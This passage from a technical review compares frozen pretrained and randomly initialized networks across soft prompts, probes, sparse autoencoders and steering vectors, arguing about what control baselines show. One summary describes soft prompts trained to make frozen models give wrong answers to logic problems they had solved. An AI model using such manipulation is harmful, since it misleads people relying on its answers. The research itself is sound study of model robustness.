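| Photographs | 61.8% | 66.3% | 4.5 | 6.5 | 77.8% | 77.7% |
| Photographs, pixel by pixel | 44.2% | 54.7% | 10.5 | 2.5 | 62.0% | 67.8% |

The frozen pretrained network beat the frozen random one on all four tasks, as Lu and colleagues had found. Their best-known claim, that a frozen language model could match a transformer trained entirely on the new task, did not hold up. Training all the weights gave better results on every task, by a wide margin on all but digits.

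The pretrained network's lead almost disappeared on digits, because the random network improved by more than six points. The lead grew on pixel-by-pixel photographs, where both networks improved but the pretrained one gained twice as much. The learning rate may not explain all of these changes, since Rothermel and colleagues also used validation data to decide when to stop training.

Researchers running a random-weights control should tune the pretrained and random networks separately and with equal effort. Reusing the pretrained network's learning rate can make the random network look worse than it is. Using a poor learning rate for both can also hide much of the benefit of pretraining, as seems to have happened on the pixel-by-pixel task.

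### Image classifiers with one trained input pattern

Elsayed and colleagues had a similar problem in 2018, when they trained a border of pixels to make frozen object classifiers recognize digits. Most of their untrained networks failed, largely because of the normalization settings that Englert and Lazić later corrected. Elsayed and colleagues had also used the same learning rate for the pretrained and untrained networks.

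Pretrained classifiers could also do other tasks when given a suitable border. They counted squares with 98 to 100 percent accuracy, classified small photographs with 59 to 69 percent accuracy, and identified digits with shuffled pixels with about 97 percent accuracy. Shuffled digits look nothing like photographs, so what the networks had learned about how objects look can't explain that last result. Elsayed and colleagues tested untrained networks only on ordinary digits, so the gap between pretrained and untrained networks on the other tasks is unknown.

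Training can also make a network harder to reprogram. Englert and Lazić proved this for two-layer networks trained for a very long time on two easily separated classes. Each neuron that remains active ends up pointing in one of two directions, one for each class. Suppose the new task also has two classes with opposite patterns, and each of the $d$ input values matches its class's pattern with probability $1/2 + \tau$. If the pattern points against the direction the network learned, at an angle $\theta$ to it, then whatever input program someone adds,

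$$\text{accuracy} \le \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\, e^{-2d\tau^2\cos^2\theta}.$$

With 10,000 input values, $\tau = 0.05$ and $\cos\theta = -0.3$, the limit is 50.6 percent. Counting how many values match each pattern would solve the same task almost perfectly. The program can shift the threshold between the network's two answers but can't reverse which side gets which answer. Swapping the answers in advance doesn't help in general, because tasks that need the original assignment then fail.

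A random network's neurons point in many directions, so this limit does not apply to it. Englert and Lazić did not test whether long training has this effect in realistic networks. But the proof shows that a pretrained network can do worse than a random one, as happened with soft prompts on the two-coin mixture.

### Random attention with the rest of the network trained

Dong and colleagues froze only some parts of a transformer at random values and trained the rest on the task. One version froze the query and key matrices, another froze the feed-forward layers, and a third replaced attention with a fixed random mixture of positions that ignored the input. The table gives accuracy for the first three tasks and perplexity for the last two. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the same uncertainty, so lower is better.

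| Task | Everything trained | Random queries and keys | Fixed random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop retrieval | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Ten-digit addition | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Positive or negative review | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 16.1 | 21.5 | 41.7 |
| Educational web text | 21.1 | 23.6 | 59.1 |

Networks with random queries and keys still work on every task in the table, as well as on modular addition and bracket matching, though they do noticeably worse on Wikipedia text. Fixed mixing fails on retrieval and does much worse on text, where the network has to look up particular earlier words. It does well on reviews, probably because individual words reveal most of the sentiment. Random feed-forward layers hardly affect multi-hop retrieval (99.9 percent) but severely impair memorization of random answers.

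These networks had far more trained parameters than any soft prompt. In the memorization experiment, the version with random queries and keys trained 724,352 of its 790,400 parameters, or 92 percent. Even with frozen feed-forward layers, half the parameters were trainable. Dong and colleagues proved that one layer with random queries and keys can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on the current and earlier inputs. But the proof assumes that the feed-forward weights can be trained, so it does not apply to a fully frozen network. The experiments show that a transformer can often work without learned queries and keys, but they do not show that training only the input would be enough.

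The experiments also included no pretrained networks, so the differences in the table measure the value of training particular parts of a network, not the value of pretraining.

### Newer comparisons on time series

Much of the newer evidence comes from using language models to forecast series of numbers, such as electricity use or road traffic. Researchers typically train an encoder that turns the numbers into vectors and a decoder that turns the model's output into a forecast.

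Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, compared frozen pretrained and frozen random versions of GPT-2 inside one forecasting system. The pretrained version had the lower error in 14 of 16 comparisons, but never by much more than 3 percent. Simpler versions of the system, with the language model removed or replaced by a small trained layer, beat the original in 22 of 26 comparisons. The trained parts could evidently forecast well without GPT-2, so the small gap is weak evidence about what GPT-2 had learned.

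In *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) found larger gaps after training on 55 varied datasets. They tested frozen GPT-2 on ten of these and on seven datasets not used in training. The table gives the mean squared error for some of them.

| Test data | In the training collection? | Frozen pretrained | Frozen random | No language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
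| NASDAQ | No | 0.735 | 1.955 | 1.854 |
| Wind | No | 1.015 | 1.655 | 1.447 |
| Exchange rates | Yes | 0.332 | 0.426 | 0.385 |
| Road traffic | Yes | 0.401 | 0.416 | 0.377 |
| Hourly transformer readings (ETTh1) | Yes | 0.447 | 0.471 | 0.438 |

Pretrained GPT-2 had a lower squared error than the random version on all 17 datasets, with the largest gaps on unfamiliar data. But the random network is a weak baseline here. It did worse than the system with no language model on 15 of the datasets, presumably because its random layers scrambled information that the decoder needed. On five datasets, including the last two in the table, the pretrained network beat the random one but lost to the system with no language model, so pretraining only made GPT-2 less harmful there. A control experiment should therefore also test the system with the frozen network removed.

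Other recent work also finds that pretraining helps most on unfamiliar data. *LLMODE* (2026) replaced a frozen language model with trainable components, including a small transformer that started from random weights. The replacements did about as well as the frozen model on regions in the training data but much worse on new regions. Unlike a frozen random network, though, they could adapt their weights to the task. For images, *Better Together* (2025) reports that starting from the weights of the text model BERT improved an object classifier, whether or not the layers stayed frozen.

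Pretraining does not always help. In *When, Not How Much* (2026), simple classifiers trained on the features of time-series models did better with pretrained weights than with random ones in 26 of 30 comparisons, and one model accounted for all four exceptions.

### What the gap between the two networks measures

Pretrained and random networks can differ in how fast they learn as well as in final performance. In Lu and colleagues' XOR task, both networks reached 100 percent accuracy, but the pretrained one needed about a fortieth as many training steps. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) reports a similar pattern for time series. After 128 steps of training small updates to the attention weights, forecast error was 20.1 from a pretrained start and 154.5 from a random one. By step 4,096, the errors were similar.

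*Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, using a different language model (T5) and a different collection of time series. Whether random weights catch up may depend on the model and the data, so a score at one stopping point is not enough to show whether pretraining gives a lasting advantage or only a head start.

The gap also depends on which parts the researchers train. With all the light training described above, Lu and colleagues found a gap of four points on ListOps. When they trained only the output layer, the pretrained network scored 33 percent and the random one 17 percent. This comparison is unreliable, since elsewhere they report only 15 percent for a pretrained network with just its output layer trained. Still, training more parts can plausibly make up for what random layers lack. On photographs, a random network with trained normalization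 parameters scored 61.7 percent, about the same as a pretrained one without them (61.5 percent). An evaluator who wants to know how much a prefix's performance depends on pretraining therefore has to train a prefix on the random network too, since the gap may differ from the one found when other parts are trained.

A pretrained network's lead over a random one doesn't show what it learned in pretraining. Lu and colleagues also pretrained a transformer on only the bit-memory task, then froze it. It scored 97.8 percent on digits, almost the same as GPT-2's 98.0 percent, although its pretraining included no text or images. GPT-2's lead over the default random network on digits therefore isn't evidence that knowledge of language helped. On proteins, the bit-memory network scored 7.8 percent, below the random network's 9.3 percent.

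*Borrowed Geometry* placed one frozen layer of Gemma 4 31B, a Google language model, inside a trained controller for a simulated robot that handles cubes. The controller averaged 60 percent success over three runs, one of which failed completely. With random weights in that layer, success fell to about 1 percent. Even a gap this large doesn't show that the pretrained weights already perform the task, because the controller around them was trained.

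The random layer was a poor control because Gemma's attention omits the usual division by $\sqrt{k}$, and without it, random queries and keys send nearly all the attention to a single token. In the one run reported, a random layer with standard scaling also failed, so scaling alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the pretrained and random layers. Gemma had learned only from text, never from the robot's measurements or commands. The controller learned the task from recorded robot data, and the pretrained layer was far more useful to it than a random one.

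## Untrained models as a baseline for probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers also compare trained and untrained models to study what a network represents rather than how well it performs. Their most common tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property of the input from a frozen model's activations. To test whether a language model represents parts of speech, for example, a researcher runs sentences through it, records the activation vector $h$ at each word, and trains the probe to output "noun", "verb" and so on. The simplest probes are linear. They compute label probabilities as $\text{softmax}(Ah+b)$, and training adjusts only $A$ and $b$.

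The probe can label new sentences correctly even if the model doesn't represent grammar. The vector may only identify the word, and the probe may have learned from its own training examples that "dog" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a vector that preserves everything about the input. Success with a trained prefix is ambiguous in the same way, because the prefix may have learned the task during its own training.

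### Probing an untrained encoder

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tested this with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard at the time. They trained probes for part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 labels, and supertagging, which has 1,327 labels that describe in detail how a word combines with the words around it. The table compares an untrained LSTM with a language model trained on 63 million sentences. The first row shows the score from giving each word its most frequent label.

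| | Parts of speech, all probe data | Supertags, all probe data | Parts of speech, 1% of data | Supertags, 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | 89.9% | 71.6% | 81.8% | 62.3% |
| Untrained LSTM | 93.7% | 85.4% | 74.5% | 60.9% |
| Trained language model | 96.9% | 93.1% | 94.8% | 83.9% |

When the probe was trained on all the data, the untrained LSTM came within about 3 points of the trained model on part-of-speech tagging and 8 on supertagging. It also beat the most-frequent-label baseline by 14 points on supertagging, so the probe must have used the surrounding words. A random recurrent network mixes information about earlier and later words into each vector, and Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorizing combinations of neighboring words and their labels.

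Two results support this explanation. With only 1 percent of the probe's training data, about 400 sentences, the untrained network fell below the baseline, while the trained one lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags. Probes trained to name a neighboring word from the current word's vector also did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one. Training had evidently discarded some detail about individual words and made grammar easier for probes to extract.

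### Control tasks and selectivity

Instead of randomizing the model, Hewitt and Liang randomized the labels. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary receives one random part of speech and keeps it everywhere. "Dog" might always count as an adverb. The model cannot have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. The selectivity of a probe is then

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

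They tested this on ELMo, an early language model built from LSTMs. A linear probe on its first layer got 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones right, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised these accuracies to 97.3% and 92.8%, which lowered selectivity to 4.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the usual way to regularize such probes, did not help.

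Measuring selectivity can change what we conclude from an untrained baseline. Linear probes scored almost the same on ELMo's second layer (96.6 percent) and on an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's trained word vectors (96.3 percent), but selectivity was 31.4 points for the ELMo layer and 20.6 for the untrained LSTM. Individual words were harder to identify from the ELMo layer, so its probe probably relied more on grammar to reach that accuracy.

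*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure (2020)* objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solution is to memorize each word's label. Selectivity therefore depends heavily on how easily a probe can identify words. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length (2020)* proposes replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to describe the labels given the activations. This measure also penalizes complicated probes.

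Researchers still use control tasks, in adapted forms. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers (2026)* uses probes to predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into the model recovers the answer. Since states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of about 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

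A test with random labels is informative only if a probe could learn those labels. *Reasoning Theater (2026)* reports that a probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions with 88.0 percent accuracy, but scored 28.2 percent when trained on random labels. If each question had its own random label, no probe could have predicted the labels of unseen questions, and the low score would be weak evidence of whether this probe could learn the real task by itself. Hewitt and Liang's labels avoid this problem because the same words recur in the test sentences.

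### A prefix used as a probe

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) replaced the probe with prefix-tuning. They trained a prefix so that the model itself would output the label, which avoided a separate classifier that could learn the task. As a control, they compared the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, with a copy whose weights they had reset to random values, using real language tasks.

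Four of the five tasks were to label a word's part of speech, a phrase's grammatical type, a named entity's type, and a phrase's role relative to a verb. The fifth was to decide whether two expressions refer to the same thing. In the entity task, the model might receive the sentence "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", followed by a separator, the word "Disney" and an end marker, and it should then output the label for an organization. Each label was a new token whose random vectors stayed frozen, so training could change only the prefix.

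The prefix had 200 positions for the first three tasks and 20 for the other two. In a network of 12 layers and width 768, a 200-position prefix has about 3.7 million trained parameters, several times as many as the conventional probes that Li and colleagues used for comparison. The table compares the prefix with the stronger of these probes, a classifier with 512 hidden units. The last column shows the score from always predicting the most common label.

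| Task | Prefix, pretrained | Prefix, random | Classifier, pretrained | Classifier, random | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.3% | 13.1% | 94.0% | 47.9% | 12.6% |
| Phrase type | 86.7% | 36.0% | 82.1% | 45.2% | 35.7% |
| Named entity | 93.8% | 15.9% | 88.4% | 35.9% | 15.9% |
| Semantic role | 85.5% | 33.4% | 84.1% | 53.1% | 33.4% |
| Same reference | 90.5% | 78.3% | 87.1% | 78.3% | 78.3% |

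On pretrained GPT-2, the prefix did at least as well as the classifier on every task. On random GPT-2, it learned little more than which label was most common. Li and colleagues conclude that a prefix learns much less about the task by itself than a classifier does, and that pretrained GPT-2 therefore encodes the five properties.

Their control task undermines the first half of this conclusion. Following Hewitt and Liang, they assigned each word a random part of speech and retrained the prefix.

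| Part-of-speech task | Prefix, pretrained | Prefix, random | Classifier, pretrained | Classifier, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 94.3% | 13.1% | 94.0% | 47.9% |
| Random labels | 74.5% | 7.7% | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Selectivity | 19.8 | 5.5 | 24.4 | 2.2 |

With a trained prefix, pretrained GPT-2 gave the correct randomly assigned label 74.5 percent of the time. Those labels did not exist until long after pretraining, so they must have come from the prefix. A randomly initialized copy with a trained prefix scored only 7.7 percent, when always guessing the most common label would have scored 6.6 percent. A gap of 67 points between a pretrained model and a random one can therefore appear even when the pretrained model lacked the ability before the prefix was trained. Pretraining supplied a network in which a prefix can easily attach an answer to each word.

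Li and colleagues instead question control tasks as a measure of selectivity, because they had expected the score to depend only on the probe and it depends heavily on the model. That criticism is fair, but it also applies to their random-weights control. A low score on that control shows that the prefix could not teach the task to a random network, but not whether it could teach the task to a pretrained one.

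On pretrained GPT-2, the prefix still scores 20 points higher with the real labels than with the random ones, which is some evidence that the model represents parts of speech. If the model's vectors for nouns are similar, the prefix can learn to label many nouns at once, whereas it has to learn random labels word by word.

The 74.5 percent result also qualifies an earlier one. In the translation experiment by Petrov and colleagues, training a prefix taught a four-layer model almost none of the intended Spanish words, which suggested that prefixes cannot store a separate answer for each word. Here the prefix was about 55 times as large, the model had 12 layers, and there were only 48 possible answers. Frequent words also count many times in running text, so the prefix could score well without learning the labels of rare ones.

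The reason the prefix failed on random GPT-2 is less clear. Li and colleagues suggest that noise in the random layers prevents it from learning. The prefix also has to get information about the word to the end of the input, where the model outputs its answer, while the classifier reads the activations at the word itself. With GPT-2's usual initial weights, attention is nearly even, so the final position receives a roughly equal mix of information from the whole sentence. Within a layer, a prefix cannot focus this attention on particular words. Li and colleagues also trained for only one pass through the data, which may have been too short for the random network. The near-zero gains therefore do not rule out that some prefix could have worked.

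### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A probe looks for a property that the researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead tries to discover what a model represents without labels. It is a small network that turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $h$, called latents, and then reconstructs $x$ from them:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat x = W_D h + b_D.$$

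Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes $\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\|h\|_1$, which favors accurate reconstruction from few active latents. Researchers hope that each latent then stands for one understandable concept, such as legal language. There are too many latents to inspect by hand, so researchers have a language model write an explanation of each one from texts that activate it. A model then uses the explanation to predict where the latent is active in other texts, and how well it predicts this is the latent's automatic interpretability score.

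Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first used Pythia's published weights from before training. The second replaced the trained weights in each matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. The third did the same but kept the trained embeddings and unembedding. As another control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

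The interpretability scores of the trained and random models were similar, especially for the larger models, while the noise control scored near chance. Reconstruction accuracy was often similar too. Training the autoencoders on ten times as much data did not change the pattern in the two models tested.

What did separate the two was how many different tokens activated a latent. Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of a latent's activation across tokens,

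$$-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of its activation that falls on token $t$. A latent that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models it stayed low, and latents with higher entropy tended to have poor explanations. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

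In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, the strongest activations of one latent in the twelfth layer all fell on the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, training equipment or shoes. Such a latent is easy to explain, but it only detects a word. Random layers can preserve a word's identity because they apply the same function to every occurrence. If the input is a sum of a few distinct directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$, which is still a sum of a few directions with the same coefficients. The noise control removes the fixed link between a word and its vector, which would explain the control's low scores.

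*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison on one layer of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a wider set of measures. Several rely on probes for known properties, such as a person's profession, the topic of a news story or the language of a text. Linear probes on the residual stream were 94 percent accurate in the trained model and 84 percent accurate in the untrained one. Most of these properties depend on which words a text contains, and the probes used activations averaged over all its tokens, so random layers could easily preserve enough information for the probes to do well.

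The autoencoders distinguished the trained model from the random one more clearly. The trained model scored much higher in sparse probing, which limits the probe to a few latents. It also did much better on a test that deletes latents to remove gender information from a profession classifier. Autoencoders on the random model did about as well as or worse than reading individual residual-stream values. Automatic interpretability again showed only a slight advantage for the trained model, although Karvonen and colleagues used a different scoring task from Heap and colleagues.

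The random model scored better on one measure, which tests whether deleting the latents related to one class worsens only the probe for that class. Karvonen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because the measure records only changes in accuracy, and the probes on the random model started from much lower accuracy.

*The Signs Were Always There (2026)*, which looks for concepts in single activation dimensions, also found a clear difference between trained and random models. Scores were 0.60 to 0.68 on random versions of three recent models and 0.76 to 0.84 on the trained versions, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the above-chance scores on the random models to similarities between input embeddings that survive the random layers.

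### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomized part of the autoencoder. Their experiments therefore test the measures used to evaluate autoencoders, and cannot show what an untrained language model contains. One baseline froze the decoder's directions at random values. Another let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. A third froze the encoder, which determines when each latent is active. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B with about 160 active latents per token. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

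| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they report that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders. No single baseline matches on every measure, since the one that comes closest on probing does badly on editing. In 30 comparisons on each measure, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 on variance explained, 21 on sparse probing and 20 on causal editing. A decoder with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction also isn't really random, because a vector of length 1 can still have a learned component of length 0.6 at right angles to that direction.

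The baselines still score well enough that a good score is weak evidence of meaningful latents. On automatic interpretability, the decoder that stayed near its random initialization scored 0.88, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Three of four autoencoder designs explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features.

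### Information that is present and information that is computed

A high score on an untrained model can mean that the information in the input survived the random layers. A network's activations are a function $f(x)$ of its input, and no function can add information about a label $y$:

$$I(f(x);y) \le I(x;y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The two sides are equal whenever different inputs always produce different activations, which can be true of random layers as well as trained ones. Training therefore cannot put more information about parts of speech into the activations than the sentence already contains. It can only make that information easier to extract, which is why restricting the probe or its training data separates trained models from untrained ones.

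In an experiment on modular addition, Zhong and Andreas trained only the unembedding of a random transformer, which amounts to fitting a linear probe to its last layer. The probe learned nearly half of the training pairs, so the activations must have preserved a good deal about the two numbers. But it failed on new pairs, so the random layers had not computed the sum in a form that a linear probe could read.

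A high untrained score can also mean that the measure is weak. Automatic interpretability gives higher scores to latents that are easy to explain, such as those that detect a single word. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability (2025)* describes this kind of error as a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim, as when they treat a probe's ability to decode a concept as evidence that the network computes it. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study where a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper shows that a probe can predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a completely random BERT, and it recommends testing every such finding against randomized versions of the network.

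None of these results shows an untrained model performing a task, because a probe produces the answer outside the model. In the coin-flip experiment, by contrast, the frozen random layers and unembedding produced the prediction. The difference was large in random GPT-2, where a classifier identified the part of speech from the activations 48 percent of the time, but a prefix could hardly make the network output anything except the most common label. The classifier had not found much grammar either, since it did almost as well with random labels.

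Even in a trained model, information that a probe can read may matter little to the model's own predictions. For each of five properties, Li and colleagues searched for the 96 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads that mattered most, removed them, and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Part of speech had the highest probing accuracy, but removing the heads for named entities did the most damage, raising the loss from 3.42 to 7.64. Removing 96 heads at random raised it to 6.94, so most of the damage came from losing so many heads.

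## Whether prefix and steering gains on pretrained models show latent ability

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report that a few trained vectors greatly improved a frozen pretrained model, and conclude that the model already had the ability. Such an improvement is better evidence of latent ability than a successful probe, because the model itself produces the answers. But the experiments described below used only pretrained models, so they don't show how much trained vectors would improve a randomly initialized model.

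### Steering vectors for mathematics

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, asked whether reinforcement learning gives language models new reasoning skills or strengthens existing ones. In this kind of training, the model attempts each problem many times, and the optimizer makes the successful attempts more likely. Sinii and colleagues froze four pretrained models and trained one steering vector per layer, added at every position. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of width 4,096, so they trained 131,072 numbers, or about 0.0016 percent of the model. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, they trained 43,008.

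Training used either 8,790 grade-school word problems (GSM8K) or 12,000 competition problems (MATH). The table gives accuracy averaged over eight attempts per test problem, with training and test problems drawn from the same collection.

| Model and problems | Before training | Steering vectors trained | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.6% | 73.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 1.5% | 51.4% | 44.5% |
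| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 1.1% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.8% | 22.1% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% |

Sinii and colleagues read these results as evidence that the reasoning skills existed before reinforcement learning. Their argument depends on what they call a working assumption, that a steering vector can amplify features the network already contains but cannot create new ones. Under that assumption, any gain counts as latent ability. In the abstract of the November 2025 version, they draw a narrower conclusion, about how few trained parameters such reasoning requires.

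The starting scores are misleadingly low because an answer counts only if the model puts it inside a LaTeX box command, which a model without instruction training is unlikely to do. The instruction-trained Llama started at 66 percent, compared with 1 percent for the plain one. Some of the largest gains in the table therefore probably came from teaching the model to box its answer.

The best evidence for latent ability comes from training on one set of problems and testing on the other. Vectors trained on grade-school problems brought Llama 3.1 8B to 22.8 percent on the competition problems, slightly more than vectors trained on competition problems did. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 48.7 percent with the grade-school vectors and 51.4 percent with the competition vectors. The grade-school problems could have taught the answer format and the habit of working step by step, but they could hardly have taught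 the more advanced mathematics.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a 2025 follow-up by Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, lets us see how much of such a gain requires no trained numbers. They trained 28 vectors of width 3,584 (100,352 numbers) on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using a collection of mathematics problems called DeepScaleR. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 14.3 to 42.9 percent, compared with 43.8 percent when they trained all the weights.

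These scores come from sampling, where the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. When the unmodified model always picked the most likely token, it scored 24.8 percent. Adding the word "To" to the end of each prompt raised its accuracy by another 10 to 11 points. Sinii and colleagues had found this word by examining a vector trained only at the last layer, which mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". With both changes, the unmodified model scores about 35 percent, which is more than 70 percent of the improvement from 14.3 to 42.9 percent. Neither change can contain a method for solving mathematics problems, so that much of the improvement was already available in the pretrained model.

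The results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are similar. The vectors raised its accuracy with sampling from 11.7 to 25.8 percent, but the unmodified model already scored 21.5 percent when it always picked the most likely token.

Sinii and colleagues also moved vectors between related models. Vectors trained on the plain Qwen2.5-1.5B had 94 percent as much effect in the instruction-trained version as that version's own vectors. They take such transfer as a sign that further training largely preserves the useful directions. But the transfer is weak evidence of latent ability, because the two models have similar weights and vectors that added a new solution could transfer just as well.

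### Soft prompts for reasoning and other behavior

Xu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *How You Begin is How You Reason*, used reinforcement learning on 7,500 MATH problems to train two soft prompts for each frozen model, with an extra reward for producing recognizably different solutions. Each prompt started from a written instruction, such as one to divide the problem into separate cases. If each instruction token became one vector, the two prompts had roughly 55 vectors in total, or about 140,000 numbers at the width of Qwen3-4B.

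| Qwen3-4B, average accuracy over four attempts | GSM8K | MATH test problems |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 59.7% | 30.0% |
| Written instructions | 53.5% | 27.5% |
| Trained soft prompts | 76.1% | 50.5% |
| All weights trained | 86.6% | 59.8% |

Xu and colleagues describe the prompts as opening different regions of the model's reasoning space, which amounts to a claim of latent ability. The written instructions that the vectors started from lowered accuracy, so the trained vectors contributed something the instructions did not.

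Their results also include a test of latent ability without training. Without any prompt, Qwen3-4B solved 90.6 percent of the GSM8K problems at least once in four attempts. It could therefore already solve most of these problems some of the time, and the trained prompts made it more reliable. The case is less clear on MATH, where the unprompted model solved 52.0 percent at least once and the prompted one solved 69.2 percent. The unprompted model might have solved more with additional attempts.

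The simplest evidence that a pretrained model already had an ability is a written instruction that works as well as the trained vector. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained the embedding of one new word so that a frozen Mistral 7B would give short answers. Training these 4,096 numbers cut the average answer from 303 words to 53. A written instruction cut it to 55, which shows, without a random-weights control, that the model could already write short answers.

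A trained prompt can also work on new examples without improving reasoning. Chen (2026), in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, trained soft prompts to make frozen models give wrong answers to logic problems they had previously solved, for example by calling a valid argument invalid. On argument forms absent from training, the prompts changed 72 to 90 percent of one Qwen model's targeted answers, depending on the wording. Chen traced most of the effect to a broad preference for one answer. On a test set where that answer was usually correct, the same preference would have looked like better reasoning.

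### Constant vectors in image generators

The strongest recent claim about steering comes from *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026), which covers transformers that generate images and video. Meral and colleagues started with models that reinforcement learning had improved at tasks such as drawing requested words. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they froze the original model and trained 188 steering vectors, 288,768 numbers in total, to match the improved model's predictions. They used up to 10,000 training prompts, although 64 were nearly enough for the word-drawing task. Across six image models, vectors trained this way recovered 90.0 to 96.3 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning.

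Meral and colleagues hypothesize that reinforcement learning mainly steers a model toward what it can already compute. They note that the vectors are the same for every prompt, so whatever depends on the requested words must come from the frozen model. That is correct, but it does not show whether the ability was latent or taught. In the coin-flip experiment, the six trained vectors were also the same for every sequence, and the random network still produced predictions that depended on the flips. A fixed set of vectors can supply a rule that the network then applies to each new input.

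In one case from the same experiments, the vectors did add new information. Meral and colleagues took models that had learned to draw six fictional people from example pictures, and trained steering vectors to reproduce that change. The vectors recovered 68 to 83 percent of the gain in likeness. The original model could draw faces but had no information about what these people looked like, so that information must have come from the vectors.

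One difference between the two cases favors Meral and colleagues' reading. LoRA updates with the same number of trained parameters recovered more of the likeness than steering vectors did. But for the gains from reinforcement learning, LoRA showed no clear advantage on any of the models they compared, and it did considerably worse on one video model. This suggests that those gains required less new computation than learning a face.

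Meral and colleagues also tried random vectors of the same lengths as the trained ones. The random vectors lowered the images' score for predicted human preference by 4.7 points, whereas the trained vectors raised it by 1.4. This shows that the vectors' directions matter, but not what pretraining contributed, because the network was pretrained in both cases.

### Training only the biases of a random network

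A literature search found no published test of trained steering vectors on an untrained transformer. The closest counterpart is *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024), which studies simpler networks. A bias is a constant added to a neuron's input, and steering vectors act as biases. If neuron $i$ has input weights $B_i$, adding a vector $s$ to its input gives

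$$B_i(x+s) = B_i x + B_i s,$$

where the last term is the same for every input $x$.

Williams and colleagues consider a network with one hidden layer,

$$y(x) = \sum_i A_i\,\phi(B_i x + b_i),$$

where $\phi$ can be the ReLU function, as in sparse autoencoders. The weights $A_i$ and $B_i$ are random and frozen, and training changes only the biases $b_i$. They proved that a wide enough network of this kind can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs, with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

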